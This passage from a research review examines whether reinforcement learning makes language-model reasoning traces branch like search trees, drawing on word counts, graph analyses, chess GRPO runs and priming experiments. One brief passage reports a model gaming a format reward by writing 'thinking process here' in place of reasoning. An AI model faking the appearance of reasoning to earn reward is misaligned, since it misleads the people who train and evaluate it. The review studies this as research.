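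The extra tokens may also help the computation in ways their ordinary meaning doesn't reveal. Wei and colleagues found that a row of dots could not replace reasoning steps, but their models had never been trained to use dots. *State over Tokens* proposes that the tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, whatever they mean as English. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), removing everything except numbers and symbols from the chains had little effect on performance, which suggests that stored intermediate results mattered more than the sentences around them. If so, a phrase such as "let me try another way" could be unnecessary even when the calculations in the trace are essential.

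### What counting "wait" misses

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on fewer than 5,000 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Their main runs used the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE++ instead of GRPO, but also rewarded answers and format by rule. They compared the rewards of responses with and without a particular word.

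Responses with "wait" or "verify" scored higher than those without, while responses with "recheck" scored lower. Responses with "re-evaluate" scored much higher, but those with "reevaluate" scored lower. The two spellings mean the same thing, so the hyphen itself can't make the search better or worse. Xie and colleagues note that the unhyphenated spelling almost never appeared and suggest that the model did better with spellings common in its pretraining text. They also suggest that "recheck" signals uncertainty, in which case the low scores may come from the difficulty of the puzzle rather than from the check.

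Counting words like "wait" can produce both false positives and false negatives. In one looping trace from Pipis and colleagues' study, the model writes "wait" again and again while restating that the letters in a pair are in alphabetical order, so the trace would score as highly reflective. The depth-first Countdown trace contains no "wait" but still branches. The detector in *The Illusion of Insight* relies on explicit cues, so it can also miss a change of approach that the model doesn't announce.

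Xie and colleagues found that reflective words became more common gradually, and that some reflective behaviour was present by step 10. This makes a sudden "aha moment" less likely in their run, but the increase could be due to longer responses, as with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's word counts. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues against treating reasoning traces as thinking at all.

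Reward can also directly encourage the appearance of reasoning. When Xie and colleagues used an early version of their format reward, their model sometimes repeated the question or wrote a phrase like "thinking process here" instead of reasoning, so they had to tighten the rules.

### Why a check that changes nothing can still matter

When most first answers are right, a good check mostly confirms them, so the small share of successful corrections in *First Try Matters* understates what reflection does. Suppose 81 of 100 traces have a correct first answer and each trace then gives three more candidate answers. If four traces change from wrong to right and none change the other way, only 4 of the 300 reflections (1.3%) are corrections, but they fix 4 of the 19 wrong first answers (21%).

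The numbers in this example are close to a real result. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to end Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first candidate answer. The model used about 30% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Some of the loss may come from the detector stopping too early, but the model appears to benefit modestly from continuing.

Checking a finished answer helps on easier problems as well as hard ones. Stopping early lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on AIME 2025 and by 3.0 on MATH500, which is much easier. But the error rate more than doubled on MATH500, from 2.6% to 5.6%, while it rose by about a fifth on AIME 2025, from 29.2% to 35.0%. Kang and colleagues also found that models took longer to reach a first candidate answer on harder problems and reflected less afterwards, so any search that matters on those problems probably happens earlier in the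 trace.

Further attempts do help on some problems. In Setlur and colleagues' Countdown experiments, models kept improving when given many more tokens. That would be hard to explain if the later attempts contributed nothing to the answers.

### Sentences that steer the answer

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested which sentences in a trace affect the final answer. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

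For each sentence, the test works as follows:

1. The model continues the trace 100 times from just before the sentence, so it may write something different in its place.
2. The model continues 100 times from just after the sentence, which stays as it was.
3. The researchers discard continuations from step 1 whose replacement sentence means much the same as the original.
4. They measure how far the two sets of final answers differ, using KL divergence.

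Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that backtracked, had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. But in a simpler test, where Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once, calculations shifted the answers most. They explain that a calculation can be necessary and yet already determined by an earlier decision, so the model would probably have reached it anyway. In the longer test, the calculation's influence is counted toward the earlier sentence that led to it.

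This is good evidence against the claim that written exploration never matters, and it doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues. Bogdan and colleagues left out the part of each trace after the model had settled on an answer, which is where much of the confirmatory checking would be. They also chose problems the model could easily have got right or wrong, so a single sentence was more likely to make a difference than in a typical trace. The category that includes backtracking also includes plain expressions of confusion, and we can't tell from a high influence score whether the model returned to an intermediate step or started over.

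## Do traces become more tree-like during training?

Researchers can distinguish a return to an intermediate step from a fresh start only if they record where each step of a trace continues from. Several groups have therefore converted traces into graphs, in which each node is a step or a state of the problem and each link connects a node to one that followed it. They disagree on what should count as a node, and only some compared models before and after reinforcement learning. Their results can look contradictory because they built the graphs differently.

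### Turning a trace into a graph

Researchers have used four kinds of node:

- Moves. If a trace uses a fixed notation, such as chess moves or Countdown equations, a program can read each step and work out the exact state of the problem.
- Groups of similar sentences. Matsutani and colleagues converted each sentence into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and sorted the results into 2,000 clusters. Each cluster is a node.
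- Groups of similar internal states. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Reasoning*, averaged a model's internal activations over each line of a trace and sorted the averages into 200 clusters.
- Claims. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) used language models to list every claim that a trace makes about a puzzle, along with the earlier claims it follows from.

Only parsed moves identify the state of the problem exactly. Clustering instead tends to group lines that do the same kind of thing. For example, one of Minegishi and colleagues' nodes contains "Total chairs: 22 + 66 = 88" and "Total sofas: 20 + 64 = 84", which are both additions but calculate different quantities.

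A graph also loses information if it keeps the links but not the order of the steps. *ReJump* (2025) avoids this by describing each trace in two layers. The tree layer contains the partial solutions, and the jump layer lists the order in which the trace visits them. Here are both layers for the two longer Countdown traces from the first section, with the start as node 0 and repeated steps merged:

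```
Tree layer (the same for both traces)

0 ── 1 (56) ─┬─ 2 (59) ── 3 (57)
             ├─ 4 (54) ── 5 (51)
             └─ 6 (6)  ── 7 (50)

Jump layer

With backtracking:   0 1 2 3   1 4 5     1 6 7
With restarts:       0 1 2 3   0 1 4 5   0 1 6 7
```

The jump layer preserves a difference that merging removes from the tree. *ReJump* also labels each return to an earlier node as *verify* if it is to check a step, or *backtrack* if it is to explore an alternative. Only backtracking adds a branch. *STOP* (2026), a paper on shortening long traces, likewise calculates some metrics from the tree and others from the order of the original text.

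### Measuring breadth and depth

The studies in this section use these measures of a tree's shape:

- Depth, D, is the number of links between the start and the most distant node.
- The average branching factor is the mean number of children, counting only nodes that have at least one.
- The width-to-depth ratio is the number of leaves (nodes without children) divided by D.
- The effective branching factor is N^(1/D), where N is the number of nodes. A tree with 81 nodes and a depth of 4 has an effective branching factor of 3, because 3⁴ = 81.
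- The revisit rate is the share of steps that return to a node the trace has already visited.

The Countdown tree above has eight nodes, three leaves and a depth of 3. Its width-to-depth ratio is 1, its average branching factor is 1.4 and its effective branching factor is 2. The straight chain for the same puzzle has four nodes and one leaf. Its average branching factor is 1, but its effective branching factor is 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The effective branching factor is therefore better for comparing trees of similar depth than for deciding whether a trace branches.

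All three measures of breadth also rise when lines become shorter. Take a tree with six lines that separate at the start and never branch again:

| | Four moves per line | Three moves per line |
|---|---|---|
| Width-to-depth ratio | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Average branching factor | 1.26 | 1.38 |
| Effective branching factor | 2.24 | 2.67 |

If a model looks one move less far ahead, it seems to search more broadly, even though it considers no more alternatives. An increase in breadth is therefore weak evidence of broader search unless depth stays about the same.

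### Chess models that write trees

Shen and colleagues measure most directly how a written tree changes during GRPO. They pretrained small models from scratch on human chess games, used SFT to teach them to write out possible lines of play, and then applied GRPO to chess puzzles. The traces contain only chess moves, so a program can reconstruct the tree in each one.

They made the SFT traces as follows:

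1. A pretrained model with 200 million parameters proposes eight first moves for a puzzle.
2. The same model plays out several continuations from each first move, about eight on average, with an average length of about five moves.
3. A program merges continuations with the same opening moves into a tree.
4. The program writes out the tree depth-first, with one line of play for each leaf.
5. A chess engine picks the best continuation, which becomes the answer.

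Every line starts from the puzzle position, so lines that share an opening repeat it. In a trace that Shen and colleagues print, White can give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. The model writes 15 lines with six different first moves. It first mentions the checkmate in line 10, then writes it twice more as a separate line. Three of the other lines begin by moving a bishop to f4 (in standard notation, White's and Black's moves alternate):

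```
Bf4  Nxf4  Qxf4  Bf5  Qe5+  Be7
Bf4  Bg7   Nxf7  Rf8
Bf4  Be7   Be5
```

These lines branch at Black's reply. They don't show that the model gave up on one idea and tried another, because a chess player needs an answer to every good reply. In Countdown, a new branch is another way to reach the target, and one successful branch is enough.

For GRPO, the models wrote eight rollouts per puzzle, and each rollout received a reward of 1 only if every move of its solution was correct. Shen and colleagues tracked the traces of two models, with 20 million and 50 million parameters. The width-to-depth ratio and both branching factors rose modestly, while the maximum depth stayed flat or fell slightly. The traces also followed depth-first order less strictly and revisited earlier lines more often.

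The moves inside the trees improved more clearly. The chess engine Stockfish gave higher rankings to both the models' candidate moves and the replies they predicted for their opponent. The traces included the correct first move more often, and the models got better at choosing the best move they had considered. Shen and colleagues also checked whether each tree contained the first one, two, three or four plies of the solution (a ply is a move by one side). Training helped at all four lengths, but the gains shrank quickly as the lines got longer. After 1,000 training steps, few of the larger model's rollouts contained all four plies.

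The slight fall in depth may explain part of the increase in breadth, but probably not all of it, because the number of distinct candidate moves the smaller model proposed also rose during training. This is good evidence that GRPO can make a written tree a little broader, but there is no sign that it makes the tree deeper.

The revisits are harder to interpret. A good search may return to a line after finding that the others are worse, which would lower its agreement with depth-first order. But a model that repeats itself would produce the same statistics. Writing the checkmate three times, as in the example above, raises the revisit rate without adding anything to the tree.

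The experiment can't show that reward creates a tree, because SFT had already taught the models to write one. The pretraining games contained no reasoning traces, so the format came entirely from the SFT examples. To make those examples, the 200-million-parameter model sampled continuations separately and a program then arranged them as a tree, so they don't record a search in which one result led to the next attempt. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that traces in another format might change differently under reinforcement learning.

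In a separate test before GRPO, they replaced the opponent's replies in a model's trace with the correct ones and let the model continue, which improved its accuracy. This suggests the model uses what it writes in the branches, although the correct replies may also have given away part of the solution.

### Sharpening in the choice of move

In chess, the sharpening hypothesis can also be tested one decision at a time, because each position has a limited number of legal moves. For the 50-million-parameter model, Shen and colleagues estimated the probability of every legal move by averaging over 128 traces per puzzle. They then raised the probabilities after SFT to a power α, chosen to match the probabilities after GRPO as closely as possible. Pure sharpening would give a perfect fit with α above 1.

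The best α for all puzzles together was 1.05 after 50 training steps and 1.35 after 750, so the model did become more decisive on average. But the fit was poor. Sharpening with this single α removed only 3% of the difference between the two sets of probabilities at step 50 and 17% at step 750. (The measure of difference was Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence.)

Part of the problem was using the same α for every puzzle. When Shen and colleagues fitted α separately for each puzzle, the median α at step 750 was 1.72, and sharpening removed 49% of the difference for the median puzzle. That share ranged from 8% to 93% across the middle half of puzzles, so sharpening describes the change well on some puzzles and hardly at all on others.

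Shen and colleagues also sorted the changes by what happened to the correct move. They highlight three categories:

- In *ground-truth amplification*, the correct move was already among the model's top three and became more likely. This was the main change on easy puzzles.
- In *tail discovery*, the correct move had a probability below 5% and rose into the top three.
- In *wrong-mode amplification*, the correct move stayed outside the top three, while the wrong move that the model had originally preferred became more likely.

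Tail discovery and wrong-mode amplification were both more common on harder puzzles. On one very hard puzzle, the pretrained model assigned about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. GRPO made the correct move the most likely, but another wrong move still had substantial probability. These mixed effects help explain why pass@1 improved in these experiments while pass@16 barely changed for the larger models.

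Tail discovery is weaker evidence of a new ability than the name suggests. A move with a probability of 3% has a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, so the model could already produce many of these moves after SFT. The result is evidence against uniform sharpening but is compatible with the broader view that reward selects from what a model can already do.

The variety in the model's choice of moves fell much more than the variety in its traces. The entropy of the move distribution fell from 1.370 to 0.705, while the average token entropy in the traces fell only from 0.536 to 0.492. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and wording in ProRL.

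### Fewer distinct traces across many samples

Matsutani and colleagues worked with ordinary language and much larger models. They compared four versions of publicly available models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters: a base model, the base model after reinforcement learning, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and a distilled model after further reinforcement learning. They drew 256 samples from each version for every problem in three sets of contest mathematics, and also tested the 7-billion-parameter models on programming.

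Samples with similar overlapping sequences of characters were grouped and counted as one distinct trace. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of distinct wrong traces, whether it started from a base model or a distilled one. It also reduced the number of distinct correct traces. SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces increased the number of distinct correct traces, but many wrong ones remained.

A drop in distinct wrong traces is partly expected, since a more accurate model writes fewer wrong traces. The drop in distinct correct traces is more informative, because it happened even though more of the samples were correct. But the comparison measures similarity of wording, so two traces that use the same method can count as distinct if they phrase it differently.

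The graphs that Matsutani and colleagues built from clustered sentences give a similar picture. For each problem and model, they linked two nodes whenever one followed the other in any of the 256 samples. They then ranked the nodes by how often the samples visited them. Visits fell roughly exponentially with rank:

visits at rank R ∝ e^(−λR)

Reinforcement learning made this decline about 2.5 times as steep, while SFT made it about a third as steep. If the number of visits halved every 100 ranks in the base model, for example, it would halve every 40 ranks after reinforcement learning. The same pattern held for the number of links per node and for how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. Reinforcement learning therefore concentrated the samples on a few hub-like steps.

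These graphs combine 256 rollouts, so they describe variety across samples rather than the tree structure of any single trace. They are strong evidence that a model's samples become more alike, which is consistent with the fall in pass@k at high k.

Matsutani and colleagues also counted small patterns of four connected nodes. After reinforcement learning, patterns without loops became less common and patterns with loops became more common, which they interpret as a sign of backtracking and verification. The loops could also have other causes. They count six patterns, which is the number of ways to connect four nodes if the direction of the links doesn't matter, so they seem to ignore direction. If so, one rollout that goes from A to B to D and another that goes from A to C to D form a loop together, although neither returns to an earlier step. The graphs also had a higher density of links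 after reinforcement learning, and denser graphs tend to contain more loops.

SFT produced nearly the same mix of patterns as reinforcement learning, even though the models differed greatly in accuracy. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that local structure alone can't explain how well a model reasons.

The word "tree" can cause similar confusion. *Scheduling Your LLM Reinforcement Learning with Reasoning Trees* (2025) describes training as optimising a tree whose nodes are tokens. Its metric is the smallest number of token changes needed to bring a question's tree up to a chosen accuracy, and this number fell steadily while Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained. The finding concerns the tree of possible continuations, which can improve without any change in how often a trace backtracks.

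### Why a cycle is not a branch

Minegishi and colleagues built a separate graph for each trace, which avoids the problem of combining rollouts. They compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. On grade-school problems, the base model's graphs had few cycles, while the distilled model's had about five per trace. Cycles appeared in a larger share of traces on harder benchmarks. The researchers link these cycles to the "aha moment" reported for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

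This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The distilled model learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, so its cycles show that SFT can pass on habits from those traces, but not whether DeepSeek-R1 acquired them through its own reinforcement learning or through earlier training.

These graphs can also have a cycle without any backtracking in the trace. Suppose a straight chain of thought calculates 2 × 3 = 6, then 6 + 7 = 13, then 13 × 8 = 104. If one node stands for multiplication and another for addition, the path goes from multiplication to addition and back, forming a cycle, even though the trace never returned to an earlier result or tried an alternative.

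Longer traces also produce more cycles by chance. With only 200 nodes, a trace that changes node more than 200 times must revisit one. Since reasoning models write much longer traces than base models, some of the difference would appear even if the extra text were a single long calculation. Minegishi and colleagues define a trace's cycle count as the largest number of repeat visits to any one node, so the figure of five does not mean that a trace contains five separate loops.

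Cycles can have unhelpful causes. Minegishi and colleagues found that on AIME 2024, all of the distilled 14-billion-parameter model's graphs contained a cycle, a higher share than for the more accurate 32-billion-parameter model. They attribute this to the smaller model switching between languages.

They did follow one model through training, but with SFT instead of reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 reasoning traces and measured the diameter of its graphs, which is the longest of the shortest paths between any two nodes. The diameter was larger after 400 training steps than after 200, and larger again with an improved version of the training data. A large diameter suggests that a trace covers very different kinds of step. It doesn't measure branching, because a long straight chain can also have a large diameter.

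Cycles and branches are therefore separate properties. A tree has no cycles, but a trace moving through it creates one when it returns to an earlier step. Checking an earlier step produces a revisit but no new branch, while backtracking produces both. To use revisits as evidence of search, researchers have to look at what follows them, as *ReJump*'s distinction between verifying and backtracking requires.

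### Wider graphs and more errors

A broader graph doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. Berdoz and colleagues tested models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle and analysed the traces of three large open models, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. Their detailed results come from Tents, a puzzle about placing tents on a grid. Where possible, a program checked the claims in the traces against the puzzle.

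Their graphs can't contain cycles, because every link goes from an earlier claim to a later one. The graphs branch when two conclusions follow from the same fact. Both conclusions may be part of the solution, whereas branches in a search tree are alternatives to choose between.

Wider graphs contained a smaller share of correct claims (a correlation of −0.62), as did graphs with more claims in total (−0.67) and longer traces (−0.58). Depth was more weakly correlated with correctness (−0.26). Berdoz and colleagues explain that harder puzzles lead to both larger graphs and more mistakes, so these figures don't show that breadth causes errors. An increase in breadth could simply mean that a model is struggling with harder problems.

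To separate focus from size, Berdoz and colleagues defined *reasoning-flow efficiency*:

η = (log |V| − H) / (log |V| − log |C\*|)

Here |V| is the number of claims in the graph and |C\*| is the smallest number of claims needed to state the solution. H is the entropy of the claims visited on a random walk that starts at a random claim that depends on no others and follows random links until no further conclusion is available. It is high when the visits spread evenly over many claims and low when they concentrate on a few. An η close to 1 means a focused trace, and a lower value means a diffuse one.

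Efficiency was almost uncorrelated with token count (−0.05). Qwen3 235B solved the same Tents puzzle twice, once in a focused way and once with many claims that led nowhere. Failed traces had less than half the efficiency of successful ones. Longer traces mostly contained more checking around the solution, which agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that much of the text after a first answer confirms it.

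The links are less reliable than the claims. Berdoz and colleagues checked 200 links by hand and found 75.5% completely correct, under a strict standard that counted one missing premise as an error. When they repeated the extraction with six language models, efficiency varied by only 1.9%, but the models could all be making the same mistakes. The study also didn't include versions of the reasoning models from before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how they came to reason the way they do.

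### Backtracking before and after training

*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compares a small reasoning model before further training, after reinforcement learning and after SFT, although it counts backtracking instead of building a graph. The comparison used 100 attempts at each of 80 physics problems. Reinforcement learning left both the average trace length (about 7,100 tokens) and the overall frequency of backtracking (about 24) nearly unchanged. SFT increased the average length to 8,361 tokens but lowered the frequency of backtracking to 14.4.

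After reinforcement learning, the model's correct attempts were longer and contained more backtracking than before. The paper concludes that training moved backtracking toward problems the model could solve. But the increase could also occur because the trained model solved harder problems. Suppose correct attempts contain an average of 5 backtracks on easy problems and 20 on hard ones. If the model starts to solve more of the hard problems, the average across all its correct attempts will rise, even if the averages for easy and hard problems stay the same.

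Counts like these also depend on how a researcher detects backtracking. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to find the best explanation of a set of facts, uses a language model to judge each trace. The judge's instructions list phrases such as "Wait, that's wrong", but the paper also requires a real change of direction. A judge that relies on such phrases has the same weakness as a count of "wait".

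### How the results fit together

| Source | What it measured | Models compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Moves in each trace | Before and after GRPO, following SFT on trees | Slightly broader trees, no deeper |
| Matsutani and colleagues | Sentences across 256 samples | Public models with and without reinforcement learning | Fewer distinct traces, stronger hubs, more loops |
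| Minegishi and colleagues | Internal states in each trace | Base and distilled models | More revisits after distillation |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Claims in each trace | Three finished reasoning models | Wider graphs contain more errors |
| *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* | Counts of backtracking | Before and after reinforcement learning | Same total, with more in correct attempts |

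The studies seem to disagree mostly because they measure different things. Samples can become more alike while each one contains a slightly broader tree, and a trace can revisit the same kind of step many times without branching. The remaining disagreement is between the chess models, whose trees became broader, and the physics model, whose backtracking did not increase. The chess models had just learned to write trees and could still improve the candidates in them considerably, whereas the physics model already wrote long reasoning traces. Neither result shows what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a base model that hardly ever branches.

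There is also very little evidence about the newest systems. The large models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the models that Shen and colleagues trained in 2026 are tiny by comparison. Berdoz and colleagues point out that developers of closed models usually don't provide access to the traces, so outside researchers can't analyze them this way.

### A measurement that could settle the question

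A better test would follow one model through reinforcement learning, starting from a base model with no SFT on search traces. It would use problems such as Countdown, where a program can identify every state. At each checkpoint, the program would record whether a new attempt returned to the start or to an intermediate result, and whether it then continued in a way that had not already appeared in the trace. Setlur and colleagues already extracted the equations from their Countdown traces, so most of the method exists.

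The program would also have to count dead ends, because a model that makes fewer mistakes needs to backtrack less often. For example, 100 traces from an early checkpoint might contain 80 dead ends and return to an intermediate result after 20 of them, while 100 traces from a later checkpoint might contain 30 dead ends and return after 15. The number of returns would have fallen, but the chance of returning after a dead end would have doubled from 25% to 50%.

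A second comparison would test whether the written tree is more than a collection of independent attempts. If three attempts at the Countdown puzzle all started with 7 × 8 = 56, merging them could produce the same tree as a depth-first search. But if a model chose at random among three continuations from 56, three independent attempts would cover all three only 22% of the time, whereas a search that never repeated itself would always cover them in three tries. Researchers could therefore merge independent attempts sampled from the same checkpoint and check whether the written traces repeat fewer dead ends than the merged attempts do.

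The search view predicts that, on the same problems, the model becomes more likely to return to an intermediate result after a dead end as training proceeds, and that its traces repeat fewer failed continuations than independent attempts do. If training mainly selects better opening steps, the model should reach fewer dead ends but respond to them in much the same way. If only restarts became more common, that would mean the model had learned to keep trying, as in Setlur and colleagues' account, but not to search a tree.

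## Does the branching come from the reward or from earlier training?

It is hard to tell from a finished model whether it learned to backtrack from the reward or from earlier training. Researchers have therefore examined base models before any reward, and have added search to a model's earlier training, or kept it out, before running the same reinforcement learning.

### Reflection in base models

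Liu and colleagues gave 500 competition mathematics questions to base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and DeepSeek families. They searched the responses for 15 phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", leaving out "wait" because it produced too many false positives. They also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response reflected on its own steps.

Nearly all the base models showed self-reflection in their answers to some questions, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one response, it interrupts its reasoning with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The phrases differed by model family. "Think again" was common in Llama responses, while "re-evaluate" was common in Qwen2.5 responses and never appeared in DeepSeek ones. Liu and colleagues suspect these differences come from the pretraining data.

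A question counts if any one of its eight responses contains reflection, so if only 5% of a model's responses contained it, 34% of questions would still count. The result therefore shows that reflection appears in base models' responses before any reward is applied, but not that it is frequent or that these models search.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its correct responses were also about eight times as long. To test whether reflection went with correct answers, Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses each to questions on which the model had reflected at least once. On nearly half of these questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without. As with changes of approach, though, a model may reflect mostly when it has already gone wrong.

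### Where "wait" comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They examined 18 zero-RL runs that started from base models that almost never used the word. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. One 32-billion-parameter model improved from 10.8% to 91.4% but wrote "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens. No similar phrase, such as "hold on", took its place.

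In the OLMo-3 family, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage, the word arrived before reinforcement learning:

| OLMo-3 7B after | MATH500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| Mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| Final stage of the base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| Zero RL | 84.9% | 12.68 |

Mid-training is a later stage of pretraining that uses a smaller, selected mix of text. OLMo-3's mix included reasoning traces. SFT has the same effect. Developers had fine-tuned 14 models on reasoning traces, starting from base models that did not use the word, and 13 of them came to use it.

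Reinforcement learning can make an inherited "wait" more or less frequent, depending on the recipe. The OLMo-3 developers' recipe multiplied its rate. When Kou and colleagues ran their own version of GRPO from the same base for 400 steps, the rate fell slightly. They also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait", after which it wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it wrote the word zero times in three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Rewarding correct answers may eliminate the word when it doesn't mark a useful step in the reasoning.

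Kou and colleagues also ran a test that measures behaviour more directly than a word count. They gave OLMo-3 the beginning of a correct solution, or a copy with one arithmetic error added, and let it continue. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" within two sentences after 47.1% of the errors and 19.9% of the correct versions. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. Since the researchers supplied the errors, the change can't come from the model making more or fewer mistakes. This is good evidence that the base model already responded to errors and that reinforcement learning strengthened that response. These figures don't show whether the model then returned to an intermediate step or started over.

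### The same training for Qwen and Llama

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) ran identical reinforcement learning on two similarly sized base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, using the Countdown task. They used PPO, which they found more stable than GRPO but similar in performance. Both models started with low scores. After 250 steps, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

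To explain the gap, they had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in the traces:

- **Verification:** checking a result against the target.
- **Backtracking:** dropping an approach after noticing that it fails.
- **Subgoal setting:** choosing an intermediate result to aim for.
- **Backward chaining:** working back from the target to the given numbers.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama did. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed more of them than the smaller Llama, but still backtracked little. During training, Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either throughout.

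This definition of backtracking includes restarts, so the counts can't show that Qwen's traces became trees. Counts by a language model can also be badly wrong. In an audit by Kou and colleagues, the rate of revisions in OLMo-3 halved during reinforcement learning according to one such model's labels, from 26.0% to 12.9%, but rose from 1.3% to 15.9% according to expert labels for the same sentences. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it hit the target, so a count of reflective phrases would make it seem to search less.

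### Priming with example traces

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, so comparing them shows only a correlation. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed Llama's reasoning behaviour directly. Before reinforcement learning, they briefly trained it with SFT, a step they call *priming*, on 1,000 Countdown traces written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some sets of traces contained all four behaviours, and others contained backtracking alone or with one other behaviour.

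After priming with backtracking, Llama improved under reinforcement learning at least as much as Qwen had. Priming with empty traces, or with placeholder text as long as the real traces, left it at about 30–35%, so extra length alone did not help. Gandhi and colleagues also primed Llama with traces that showed the four behaviours but all ended in wrong answers, and it did as well as with correct ones. This makes sense if priming teaches the model to make repeated attempts and the reward later reinforces the correct ones.

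During reinforcement learning, backtracking and verification became more common in the model primed with all four behaviours, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. This is the best support for the idea that reinforcement learning amplifies a behaviour that already occurs and helps earn reward. However, every set of traces with any of the behaviours included backtracking, so it is unclear from this experiment whether verification alone would have been enough.

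Priming used the same puzzle as the later training, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried changing Llama's pretraining. They sorted documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, by whether they contained the four behaviours, which few did. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both groups as questions with a thinking process and an answer, producing two sets of 8.3 million tokens each. Llama matched Qwen under reinforcement learning after further pretraining on the set with the behaviours, but improved little after pretraining on the other set.

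The control set matters because mathematical text can help for reasons other than backtracking. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.2-3B's average on five mathematics benchmarks only from 3.3% to 6.8%. After further pretraining on mathematical text, including question–answer pairs, the same kind of reinforcement learning raised the average from 0.1% to 20.7%. They had not selected that text for backtracking.

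Gandhi and colleagues gave their two sets the same format and size, but they told Qwen to make sure the behaviours appeared when it rewrote the first set. Some of the backtracking may therefore have come from Qwen and not from the original web pages. The experiment shows that text rewritten this way can prepare a model for reinforcement learning, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary web text does so.

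### How much backtracking to put in the examples

Gandhi and colleagues' priming experiments compared examples with and without backtracking. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the amount in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, using programs they wrote to produce solutions with a set number of backtracks. In each backtrack, the trace enters a wrong branch, returns to the last valid decision and continues from there. The tasks were Countdown, Sudoku, and Arc 1D, where the solver must infer a rule that changes a row of coloured cells.

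These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after SFT and reinforcement learning, with reinforcement learning alone in the last row:

| Backtracks per SFT example | Arc 1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% | 38.9% | 14.4% |
| 1 | 86.9% | 69.7% | 0.0% |
| 2 (5 for Sudoku) | 86.1% | 60.8% | 28.9% |
| 3 (10 for Sudoku) | 84.8% | 32.4% | 0.0% |
| No SFT | 23.4% | 47.9% | 0.0% |

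Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking in the examples. Two other models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and a small Llama, also did best with no backtracks on Arc 1D and one on Countdown. The newer Qwen3.5-2B also did best with one backtrack on Countdown, scoring 47.6%, compared with 35.2% with none.

The Sudoku results are less orderly. The zeros in the table probably reflect unstable training, since the larger Qwen model scored 20.8% with one backtrack and 28.0% with ten. Its best result was 32.1% with five, while Llama did slightly better with ten (26.9%) than with five (25.2%). With only three tasks, the effect of difficulty is also hard to separate from the effects of their other differences.

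The last row of the table shows how much each kind of example contributed. On Arc 1D, examples without backtracking raised accuracy from 23.4% to 90.1%, presumably because they taught the model the rules that the program used. On Countdown, the model did worse with such examples than with none. Reinforcement learning alone produced straight chains on most other tasks, but on Countdown it produced some backtracking. Cai and colleagues found it unstructured, and the model often redid the whole calculation instead of finding the error. SFT on straight chains may have suppressed this backtracking.

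The models may also have backtracked far more than their examples did. For Countdown, Cai and colleagues list an average of 109 output tokens when the examples contain no backtracks and 796 when they contain one. An example with one backtrack takes far fewer than 796 tokens in their format. If these figures are the lengths of the trained models' outputs, as seems likely, the model that learned from single backtracks made many attempts per puzzle. RL would then have amplified a behaviour that SFT had introduced.

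The examples didn't have to be correct. In a separate experiment on eight tasks, Cai and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning, sampled new traces from it, and used either the correct or the incorrect ones as SFT examples for a fresh copy. The two kinds led to similar changes on every task except one about self-referring statements. A 7-billion-parameter model reached final accuracies of 37.5% and 40.5% on Countdown.

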